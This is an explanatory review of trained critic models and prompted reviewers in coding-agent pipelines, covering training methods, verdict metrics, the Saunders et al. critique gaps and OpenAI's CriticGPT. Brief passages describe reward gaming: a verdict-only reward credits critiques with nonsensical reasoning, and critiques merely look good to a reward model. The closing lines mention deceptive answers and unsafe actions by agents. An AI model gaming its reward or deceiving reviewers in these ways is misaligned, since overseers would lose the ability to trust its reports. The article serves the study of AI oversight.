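# Trained critique models and prompted reviewers in agent pipelines

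## What a reviewer does in an agent pipeline, and how two reviewers are compared

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a software repository. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Before anyone merges the patch, someone has to decide whether it does what was asked. Many agent pipelines give all or part of that decision to a second model, called the reviewer, which reads the work of the first model, called the author agent. A developer can create a reviewer by writing review instructions for a general language model (a prompted reviewer) or by training a model further to find faults (a trained critic). A prompted reviewer is quick to set up and improves whenever the general model does. Training a critic requires data and computing time, but the resulting model can be small and cheap to run.

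*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how hard a reviewer's job can be. A database lookup in Django, a Python web framework, accepted values other than true and false when it should have refused them. The agent edited the right code, added the guard `self.rhs not in (True, False)` and wrote a test for it. The patch looks finished, but Python treats the integer 1 as equal to True, so the guard still lets 1 through and the patch fails the official test, which the agent never sees. In the same study, 101 of 154 runs by GPT-5.4 failed the official tests, 76 of them because the patch left something out.

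The reviewer in that study reads the issue, the patch and some evidence from the run, and answers accept, reject or uncertain. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was given only the patches for nine real omissions, it accepted all nine. Depending on the pipeline, an accepted patch may be merged, and a rejected one may be returned to the author agent for revision or dropped and replaced with another attempt.

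### Critiques, scores and advice

A critique is a written account of what is wrong with a piece of work, and the author agent usually uses it to revise that work. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, built a minimal version of this process, in which one model solves a problem and a reviewer accepts the solution or rejects it with a written critique. If the solution is rejected, the solver gets one chance to revise it.

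A pipeline can use a verdict or score without a reader, as a gate, to pick one of several attempts (best-of-N selection), or as the reward when training another model. Researchers call a model with this output a verifier. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a verifier that reads the whole trajectory (the record of everything the agent did and what the environment returned) and ends with a yes or no on whether the agent resolved the issue. It writes out its reasoning first, so its output can contain a critique as well as a verdict.

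Advice comes while the agent is still working. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a critic reads the trajectory every five or ten steps and adds short, high-level guidance to the agent's context, such as a note that the agent is stuck in a loop. The agent has not finished a patch at that point, so the only hard test of the advice is the outcome of the run.

### Prompting and training

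The choice of prompt can have a large effect on a prompted reviewer's judgments. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports tests of a prompted judge on answers to questions about videos, with different sets of worked examples in the prompt. Examples that leaned towards acceptance pushed the judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above that of human raters, while examples that leaned equally far towards rejection hardly changed it. The size of the effect may not carry over to code review, which is a very different task, but a prompted reviewer's score always depends on both the model and the prompt.

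Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs. Developers pair each input, such as a task with its trajectory, with an output worth copying, such as a good critique. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of that output, given the input and the words before it. A stronger model, the teacher, usually writes the outputs, so the model being trained also learns the teacher's mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 criticise an agent's runs and trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on the critiques. Hu and Chong showed GPT-5.5 a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue, had it explain the difference, and adapted the explanations so that each fitted a single attempt.

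Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. Gandhi and colleagues sampled ten critiques at a time from their fine-tuned critic and had a language model pick the best and the worst for correctness and clarity. They kept a pair only if the better critique met both standards and the worse one missed at least one. For a trajectory $z$, a chosen critique $f_c$ and a rejected critique $f_r$, training maximises

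$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_c\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_c\mid z)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_r\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_r\mid z)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model's departures from the frozen copy count. In words: relative to where it started, the model should shift probability from the worse critique to the better one.

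A reward model outputs a number instead of text. Developers typically take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that produces a single score, and train it on labelled work. The labels may mark each item as a pass or a failure, or they may record which of two items is preferred, in which case training pushes the preferred item's score above the other's. The resulting model is fast and its scores make ranking easy, but they don't show the author agent what to fix.

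Reinforcement learning (RL) requires a way to grade reviews but no reference review to imitate. The model writes its own reviews, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Hu and Chong's rule gives +1 if the verdict agrees with the unit tests and −1 otherwise. The model writes eight reviews for each trajectory, and each is judged relative to the other seven. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its fine-tuned starting point. RL took much longer than SFT, with one pass taking about 533 hours on 128 Huawei accelerators, compared with about 15 hours for the SFT stage on 128 chips of an older type. The rule scores only the verdict, so a correct "no" with a nonsensical explanation still gets +1.

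### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 patches, of which 70 are good and 30 bad (the numbers are invented).

| | Approves | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good patches | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Bad patches | 12 | 18 | 30 |

Recall is the share of a class that the reviewer gets right. It is 90% on good work (63 of 70) and 60% on bad work (18 of 30). Precision is the share of a given verdict that is correct. It is 72% for rejections, since 18 of the 25 rejected patches were bad, and 84% for approvals (63 of 75). Overall accuracy is 81%, and balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, is 75%.

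A reviewer that approves everything catches no bad patches, yet its accuracy is 70% because 70 of the 100 patches were good. Its F1 score on good work, a common measure that combines precision and recall, is 82%. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the same as that of a coin toss or a reviewer that rejects everything.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for this measure because it does not change with the mix of good and bad work. The paper also shows that the difference a judge reports between two models is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is the sum of the two recalls minus 1. The invented reviewer has a J of 0.5, so two author agents whose real pass rates are 10 points apart would appear 5 points apart in its verdicts.

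Their case is about choosing a judge to compare models, but someone running a pipeline still needs to know the reviewer's precision. If the author agent improves until 90 patches in 100 are good, and the reviewer's two recalls stay the same, the reviewer rejects 9 good patches and 6 bad ones. Its balanced accuracy is still 75%, but the precision of its rejections has fallen from 72% to 40%, which means most of them are wrong.

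Real models come close to approving everything. Hu and Chong tested their models on 43,445 trajectories, of which 28,741 were successful. The first row and last column of the table below are calculated from their counts.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Recall on good work | Recall on bad work | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 66.2% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 56.6% | 85.4% | 0.3% | 42.9% |
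| After SFT | 65.6% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 64.9% |
| After SFT and RL | 78.1% | 85.2% | 64.1% | 74.7% |

The untrained model rejected 51 of 14,704 failed runs. Its accuracy was lower than a coin toss would give because many of its answers contained no readable verdict. Judged by accuracy alone, the critic from the SFT stage was slightly worse than no reviewer, but its recalls show that it had learned a good deal.

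*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency to approve in 14 prompted judges, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most recognised over 96% of valid feedback but under 25% of invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so their overall accuracy looked fine. Those are older models, and later work shows that the tendency isn't fixed. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only the patch, it caught 27% of defects and rejected almost no acceptable patches. With organised but unchecked notes on what might be missing, it caught 91% of defects but rejected 86% of acceptable patches.

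### Whether the criticism is true, and whether it helps

A reviewer can reject a bad patch because of a bug that isn't in it. The verdict still counts as correct, but the author agent then tries to fix that nonexistent bug. So an evaluation of the critique should also check whether the faults it describes are real and assess the revision that follows.

*CR-Bench* (2026) sorts review comments into hits on a known bug, valid suggestions and noise. Precision counts only the hits, while a separate "usefulness rate" also counts the valid suggestions. A list of known bugs is never complete, so without the second measure a correct comment about an unlisted bug would be treated as a false alarm. The drawback is that a language model must sort the comments. The successor, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), uses three such judges.

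When tested against known issues, prompted reviewers trade recall for precision. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports 23–29% recall and 7–8% precision for the coding tool Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max, and 12–20% recall and 25–38% precision for its own tool. Trained critics also face this tradeoff. Guo and colleagues note that critics such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, which learned from bugs that people had inserted, catch more problems but often nitpick.

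*RealCritic* (2025) judges a critique by the corrected solution it leads to. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) does the same for code by having a separate coding agent revise from the review comments and then running tests on the result. This method is harder to fool than a count of plausible remarks, but the result also depends on the agent doing the revision. Tanveer's pilot on 100 olympiad problems shows this dependence. The solver, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got 52 right unaided. When it reviewed its own work, it rejected 85% of its wrong answers, more than any other reviewer in the test, but also 35% of its right ones. The final score was 58, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. A model from another family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected only 56% of the wrong answers and one right answer, and the score rose to 64. Self-review did little damage only because the solver ignored 15 of its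 18 false rejections; it acted on the other three and changed all three answers to wrong ones.

Correct criticism can also be ignored. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a pipeline that has a dedicated reviewer with an open discussion among three peers. Warnings in the pipeline were right more often (86.1% against 64.4%), but a useful warning changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time, against 93.5% in the discussion, which also solved more problems. The two designs differ in several ways, so the cause is uncertain, but the results show that a reviewer's precision alone does not determine how much it helps the pipeline.

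A run without any review is therefore an essential control. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a small comparison in which a coding agent solved 33 of 44 selected tasks on its own and 32 after an ordinary prompted review. The one-task difference is noise, but the review still added to the cost of the run.

### Better than what?

Studies compare trained critics with three kinds of model, and summaries often conflate these comparisons. Comparing a critic with its untrained base model, prompted to do the same review, isolates what training added. Comparing it with a larger prompted model tests whether training can make up for size. The third comparison is with a current frontier model, one of the most capable general models available. This is the comparison that matters to a developer who could buy access to such a model instead.

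The untrained base model is a weak baseline. Hu and Chong's base model approved nearly everything, and in Gandhi and colleagues' study the 8-billion-parameter critic followed the required format in only 43.4% of its outputs before training, compared with 85.8% after SFT. Some of the gain from training therefore comes from following the format correctly. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports a related weakness in small models. When prompted to choose the best of 32 attempts at a task, they did clearly worse than the larger GLM-5.2.

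A larger model is not always a stronger baseline. When Guo and colleagues prompted reviewers with unchecked notes, Qwen3-235B caught 28% of defects and rejected 19% of acceptable patches, while Llama-3.1-8B caught 70% and rejected 75%. Neither could really tell good patches from bad ones, so outperforming Qwen3-235B there would be little evidence of a critic's skill. The reviewers being compared must also have the same evidence. Given the official test results, Llama-3.1-8B caught 98% of defects and rejected no acceptable patches, far better than GPT-4.1 did without those results.

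Showing that a trained critic beats its base model doesn't show how it compares with a frontier model. Hu and Chong leave that comparison to future work, so their rise from 57% to 78% doesn't indicate whether a prompted GPT-6 Astra would score 70% or 95%. Some studies do compare all the candidates in the same role. In *ExecCritic* (2026), for example, a 35-billion-parameter model, its RL-trained version and GPT-5.6 Sol each write tests for the same repair agents.

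In Gandhi and colleagues' results, the trained critic's measured gain depends heavily on what it is compared with. With Qwen3-32B as the author agent, the share of issues resolved was 8.8% without a critic, 10.2% with the untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, 14.4% with the trained one and 26.8% with a prompted Claude Opus 4.6. The trained critic therefore beat the untrained one by 4.2 points but fell 12.4 points short of Opus 4.6. With GPT-OSS-120B as the author agent, the untrained critic lowered the rate from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the trained one raised it to 34.8%, which is 18 points higher than with the untrained critic and 14.4 points higher than with no critic. Gandhi and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 only with the two Qwen agents, so how it would have done with GPT-OSS-120B is unknown.

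## Saunders and colleagues, 2022: the gap between producing, detecting and explaining errors

A model can recognise bad work without being able to explain what is wrong with it, and it may spot a fault in work that it could not have done better itself. The size of these gaps affects what a developer can gain by training a critic. If a model already detects most faults but leaves them out of its critiques, training mainly has to teach it to write them down, but if it doesn't detect them, training has to improve its grasp of the task. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained critics at OpenAI and proposed a way to measure on one scale how well a model produces good work, detects faults and explains them.

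### Critiques written by people

The models had to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, the passage is a story about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft, and the question is where the story is set. The answer given is a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention the video game.

Paid contractors produced the training data in three rounds. They first wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 passages, and OpenAI fine-tuned a model on them. Next they read that model's summaries, listed the faults roughly in order of severity, and often rewrote the summary to fix them. A summary counted as sound if they found no fault in it. In the last round they marked which model-written critiques were valid and helpful. The training set for this task contained 15,277 critiques, 31,279 labels for whether a summary had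 a fault, and 41,724 judgments of critiques. Saunders and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and they trained one model on all the tasks so that it would have the same knowledge when writing summaries as when critiquing them.

They then asked contractors to look for faults in summaries, either alone or with up to eight model-written critiques. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another contractor had planted. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critiques. To check whether the critiques had led people to accept false criticism, the contractors who had planted the flaws judged the criticisms people wrote. They rated 73% as valid when people worked alone and 71% when they had the critiques. The largest increase was in minor faults, though people also found more of the serious ones.

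The study includes an early comparison of a trained critic with a prompted reviewer. The reviewer started from the same pretrained model as the critic and was trained to follow instructions, like OpenAI's InstructGPT. The trained critic wrote helpful critiques more often, but people did much better than either model. The prompted model did surprisingly well given that it had no specific training in writing critiques.

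Larger models wrote better summaries. Contractors found faults in over 85% of the weakest models' summaries and under 70% of the strongest models'. The remaining faults were harder to criticise, yet larger models still wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often than smaller models did. The larger models could also use critiques to improve their summaries, while the smallest gained nothing from them. It isn't clear that the critiques were worthwhile, however, because sampling eight revisions without any critique and keeping the best one may have worked better.

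### Measuring the gaps

To compare the three abilities, Saunders and colleagues turned each into a way of choosing between two answers from the same model. Generation (G) is the average quality of a single answer, which is what a random choice would give. For discrimination (D), the model estimates the probability that each answer has a fault, and the answer with the lower estimate wins. For critique (C), the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the fault is, and the answer with the less serious fault wins. The gaps are differences in the quality of the chosen answers:

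$$\text{GD}=D-G,\qquad \text{GC}=C-G,\qquad \text{CD}=D-C$$

A positive GD gap means that the model can detect when its own answers are poor. A positive GC gap means that its critiques can help a person pick the better answer. A positive CD gap suggests that the model detects faults it fails to explain.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly (the numbers here are invented). Two attempts are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, and one is right and one is wrong the other 48% of the time. Choosing between them only matters in this last case. If a method picks the right answer in a share $s$ of those pairs, the final accuracy is $0.36+0.48s$.

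Suppose the discriminator picks correctly in 80% of mixed pairs. Suppose also that the critique identifies a real fault in the wrong answer 40% of the time, and that the person rejects every false criticism. In the other 60% of cases the person guesses at random, so the probability that the person picks correctly is $s=0.4+0.6\times0.5=0.7$.

| How the answer is chosen | Right choice in mixed pairs | Final accuracy | Gap |
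|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 60.0% | |
| By the discriminator | 80% | 74.4% | GD = 14.4 points |
| By critique | 70% | 69.6% | GC = 9.6 points |

The CD gap is 74.4 − 69.6 = 4.8 points. Summaries are not simply right or wrong, so the researchers had people rate them or compare them in pairs.

Saunders and colleagues also ran the test on four artificial tasks with answers that a program could check. The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model could not do the task at all. The CD gap was positive for summaries and for a logic puzzle (finding true and false values that satisfy a formula), but negative for addition and for reading comprehension questions. As models grew, the CD gap stayed about the same on summaries and may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, but it increased on reading comprehension. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge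 that they don't put into their critiques.

A negative CD gap seems to mean that a model explains faults it can't detect, but it comes partly from the measurement, because a person filters out false criticism in C but doesn't help with D. In the example above, if the critique found the real fault 80% of the time, choosing by critique would reach 79.2% and the CD gap would be −4.8 points. A positive gap has an innocent explanation too. The discriminator might give a summary a low score because it matches the writing style of a careless contractor, without detecting any particular fault.

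### A classifier's misses are not the critic's misses

If a discriminator captures everything a model can detect, D is a ceiling for C, and the CD gap measures how much of that a critic has yet to learn to explain. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) examined this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* while building CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for code. They trained classifiers of various sizes to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, using pairs of good and bad code and a large amount of extra data. Small classifiers did poorly, and performance improved steadily with size. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

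If the classifier's performance were a true ceiling, the critics should have caught almost nothing there. One likely reason they caught more is that the classifier gives its verdict at once, while a critic can work through the code as it writes. Saunders and colleagues had already suggested that writing a critique might help a model detect a fault. Whatever the reason, a classifier's failure to flag a bug is weak evidence that the underlying model can't find it.

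This also makes a small CD gap hard to interpret. Suppose that out of 100 bugs, a classifier catches 80 and a critic catches 75, including 10 that the classifier missed. The critic then catches only 65 of the classifier's 80, so the model can detect at least 15 bugs that its critiques leave out, and the critic has more room to improve than the gap of 5 suggests.

The 54% figure counts bugs caught but not false alarms, and a critic that lists more problems will catch more real ones by chance. The critics were also trained differently from the classifiers, which further limits the comparison. McAleese and colleagues called their conclusion tentative and left study of the gap to future work.

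### When judging is easier than doing

Multiplying two prime numbers is much quicker than recovering them from their product, so a factorisation is easy to check. Checking a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) takes as much work as producing it, because the checker has to compute it again. Most reviewing falls between these extremes, and recent measurements give a better idea of where checking is easier than producing.

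For factual knowledge, a gap between confirming and recalling appears when a model has partly learned a fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could recall it, and the gap usually closed with more training. Newer commercial models showed the same pattern when asked about stock index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could neither recall nor confirm the most obscure facts, could confirm but not recall some that were better covered, and could do both for the best covered.

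But partial knowledge may also lead a reviewer to accept outdated answers. After Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer when asked but confirmed both the old and the new one as correct. A code reviewer could plausibly accept an outdated call to a library function in the same way, although the study tested only simple facts.

On reasoning problems, the advantage also depends on which model wrote the answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and logic. Stronger models' errors were much harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and reason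 consistently from it.

That doesn't contradict the finding of Saunders and colleagues that larger models are better at criticising their own output. They increased the size of the author and the critic together, whereas the comparison here improves only the author. This is closer to a pipeline whose developer upgrades the author agent and keeps the old critic.

Problem difficulty mostly affected whether verifiers accepted correct answers. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so on hard problems they rejected correct answers because their own solution was wrong. Such a mistake appeared in the verifier's reasoning for 39.1% of the correct answers rejected on hard problems. Stronger verifiers did steadily better on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. When the model that wrote the answers was strong,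 or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

These models are old, and current ones would do better on the same problems. But the pattern held when Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with reasoning models and the larger Qwen3-235B, so there is some reason to expect it on problems that are hard for current models.

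Judging an answer is therefore easier than producing one when the reviewer can spot a fault without fully solving the problem, as with a contradiction or a failed check. The advantage mostly disappears when the reviewer has to solve a hard problem itself to know whether the answer is right. McAleese and colleagues found this limit in competition programming. They sampled many solutions to each problem, paired one that passed the tests with one that failed, and asked contractors to pick the right one within 20 minutes. Model-written critiques did not significantly help the contractors. The researchers suspected that they had used far more compute to find the solutions than to criticise them.

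Explaining an error is a further step beyond detecting it. *RealCritic* had people grade critiques from CriticBench, an older benchmark that scored a critique only by its verdict. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but 26.0% of all the critiques combined a right verdict with poor criticism, so about a third of the right verdicts came with poor criticism. A model may find it even harder to explain its own errors. Of the models *RealCritic* compared in early 2025, only o1-mini, an early reasoning model, improved its answers through self-critique.

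### Training one ability changes the others

If verifiers judge answers by solving the problems themselves, training on one ability might improve the other. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained three 7-billion-parameter models to write critiques and then tested them as solvers. GPT-4o wrote the training critiques for answers of mixed quality to 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate answers, including ones that GPT-4o had checked or written. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

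| Model | Before training | Best result from imitating answers | After training on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

Access to a strong teacher can't explain the whole difference, since GPT-4o also wrote or checked the answers in the strongest imitation runs. The length of the critiques can't explain it all either, because shorter ones still brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 55.2%. Critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini brought it to 52.0%. But a critique of a wrong answer often includes the correct reasoning, so the models may have learned to solve problems more from the corrections than from practice at finding faults.

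Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, removed that possibility by giving the model no critiques to copy. They used RL to train Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on about 40,000 pairs of answers to questions about images. The model reasoned in its own words and then chose the answer it judged better. Agreement with the recorded preference made up 90% of the reward, and correct formatting made up the other 10%.

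The trained model's average score on 24 benchmarks rose from 54.3 to 57.4. The paper reports this as a 5.7% gain, which is relative; the absolute gain is 3.1 points. Two of the benchmarks test judging, but the average gain calculated from the individual scores is still about 3 points without them. Prompting the untrained base model to reason first raised its average by only 0.1 points, so thinking before answering doesn't fully explain the gain. On two tests of agents that operate a computer or a web browser, scores rose from 2.7 to 3.5 and from 14.0 to 16.3, but these gains are too small to support much of a conclusion about agent work.

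Training models to solve visual problems did not improve their judging. Four earlier models trained this way from the same base averaged between 32.3 and 59.8 on the two judging benchmarks, compared with 61.3 for the base and 68.1 for the trained critic. The loss was at least partly reversible. When the researchers gave one of the four, ThinkLite-VL-7B, the same critic training, its judging score rose from 57.2 to 64.9 and its overall average from 56.8 to 58.2.

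## CriticGPT: a critic trained on bugs that people inserted

Saunders and colleagues had people plant flaws in summaries to test whether critiques would help others find them. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, to point them out.

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help people rather than an author agent. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors compare the model's answers, and their preferences determine the reward. This works only if the contractors notice when an answer is wrong. OpenAI explained in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler and harder for contractors to spot.

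### From an inserted bug to a reward

A contractor inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's answer to a programming question. In one example, the function was supposed to make a list of n empty lists, and ChatGPT's code correctly created a new list each time. The contractor changed it to `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but repeats the same list n times, so anything added to one entry appears in all of them. The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review.

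To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, the researchers asked contractors to run a current critic on the altered code three times and check that it missed the bug at least once. They didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for the critics and for the research team. They replaced the critic twice during the months of data collection, so contractors designed many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

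The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one the description they had just written. They rated each critique on seven-point scales for whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a hallucinated bug, and how concise and how good overall it was. Contractors tended to overrate their own descriptions but occasionally preferred a model's critique.

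McAleese and colleagues say the large majority of their training data is altered code, but the token totals they list imply a more even mix of about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones.

The researchers used these comparisons, along with data from ChatGPT's own training, to train a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings. They then used RL to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. This reward depends on the critique itself, whereas Hu and Chong's depends only on the verdict. However, it reflects the critique's quality only as far as the reward model can distinguish good critiques from ones that merely look good.

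### Why it helps to know the bug

Someone comparing two critiques of ordinary code has to judge whether their claims are true and whether both critiques missed something worse. Two raters who notice different problems may well prefer different critiques, and if they notice none, they may choose on style. When both raters know about a particular bug, they can check which critique mentions it.

The contractors agreed more often on whether a critique had caught the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick or a hallucinated problem. They also agreed more often on which critique was better overall when they had a description of a bug. They often disagreed on poorly rated, unmodified code from ChatGPT's data, which had no bug description.

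The researchers also trained critics using only comparisons of critiques of ChatGPT's original answers, with no inserted bugs. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspected that disagreement among the raters had produced a poor reward model. The critics may also have had fewer real faults to learn from, since many original answers contain no serious bug. GPT-4 scored this experiment instead of the contractors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

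### Searching for a longer critique

RL made the critic cautious. It made fewer false claims but also left out real problems. To get longer critiques without retraining it, the researchers used a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), which makes the critic write many candidate critiques and uses the reward model to choose among them. Each comment in a critique begins with a quotation from the code, and the search uses this format to force the critic to keep commenting:

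1. Add the marker that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to quote some code and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the ending of each kept critique, add the marker again and sample four continuations of each, which gives eight new candidates.
4. Keep the best two and repeat until there have been four rounds.
5. Choose one critique from all the candidates produced in any round.

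The first round produces 4 candidates and each of the other three produces 8, for a total of 28. The final choice is the candidate with the highest value of

$$\text{reward score}+\lambda\times\text{number of quoted passages}$$

where $\lambda$ is a bonus for each quoted passage. Suppose a program has three bugs and the search produces the following critiques (the numbers are invented).

| Critique | Bugs found | Bugs missed | False claims | Reward score | Total with λ = 0.2 | Total with λ = 0.5 |
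|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Long | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

Without a bonus, the search selects the short critique because it has the highest reward score. With a bonus of 0.2, it selects the medium critique, which identifies one more bug but makes one false claim. With a bonus of 0.5, it selects the long critique, which identifies all three bugs but makes two false claims. The bonus is the same for true and false comments, so the search relies on the reward model to keep out padding.

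McAleese and colleagues tried four sizes of bonus, which gave critiques with an average of two to five quoted passages. In most of their results, "CriticGPT" means the trained critic with this search, set to produce about four quoted passages. They didn't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because testing that would have required separate data collection and training for each one.

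They also applied the search to ChatGPT, using CriticGPT's reward model. ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive, but no setting made them as precise as CriticGPT's, so the search alone can't explain CriticGPT's advantage.

### How much better than ChatGPT?

The researchers tested the critics on two sets of code. One contained inserted bugs that they had kept out of training, and the other contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself. The natural bugs are more realistic, but they are also easier to find and usually less serious, since a contractor had already noticed every one of them.

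The contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On natural bugs, their preferences were as follows.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Share preferring the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against prompted ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| CriticGPT against a contractor | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

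The more usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, but all three would still be above 50%. CriticGPT beat ChatGPT and the contractors by almost the same margin, which suggests that prompted ChatGPT was about as good as the contractors at criticising natural bugs.

On inserted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Both models also caught many more of these bugs than the contractors, who reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. The researchers thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know the Python libraries involved, and some bugs were very hard to find.

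The 62.7% figure reflects both training and search, because CriticGPT chose from 28 candidates while ChatGPT was only prompted. Both models started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the pre-trained model), but the production version of ChatGPT had the advantage of much more training after that. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. The researchers attributed this to CriticGPT's caution and the smaller amount of compute used to train it.

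For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, with settings and a training time closer to the critic's, and chose the checkpoint that was best at catching inserted bugs. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than this version. This is the study's best evidence that the critique data itself was useful, since neither the search nor a large difference in compute can explain the result.

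The researchers also trained smaller models of the GPT-4 family and measured how the share of missed bugs fell as pre-training compute increased. By extending the trend for prompted ChatGPT, they estimated that it would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search.

They called this extrapolation naive. It extends the trend well beyond the largest model they tested and applies only to inserted bugs, the kind the critic was trained on. It also holds only if nothing else changed in how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Newer models differ in much more than pre-training compute, so we can't use the estimate to tell when a prompted model would have caught up.

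When OpenAI did this work, the model behind ChatGPT was one of the strongest available, so comparing CriticGPT with it showed a developer roughly what the training had added and whether the critic was better than the best model they could prompt. That version of ChatGPT is now several generations old. The comparison with the matched baseline is still good evidence that critique data can improve a model, but the 62.7% figure is weak evidence of how a critic trained this way would compare with a current frontier model.

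### Critic and contractor together

In the tests of human-machine teams, contractors received a critique from CriticGPT and could edit it before submitting it as their own. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones.

Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote critiques that were more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. Their critiques contained fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided contractors. The contractors therefore mostly filtered out CriticGPT's false claims.

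In its announcement, OpenAI said that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time, meaning that another contractor preferred the critique from the team of person and model that often. CriticGPT alone beat unaided people about as often, so these preferences don't show that adding a person made the critiques better overall. The clearest benefit of adding a person was that the team made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone.

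Deleting false comments doesn't help with bugs the critic missed. Later research suggests people may be less likely to correct a model's errors when the model assists them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including deceptive answers and unsafe actions by agents. In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from the model Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The researchers took the most common answer from three raters.

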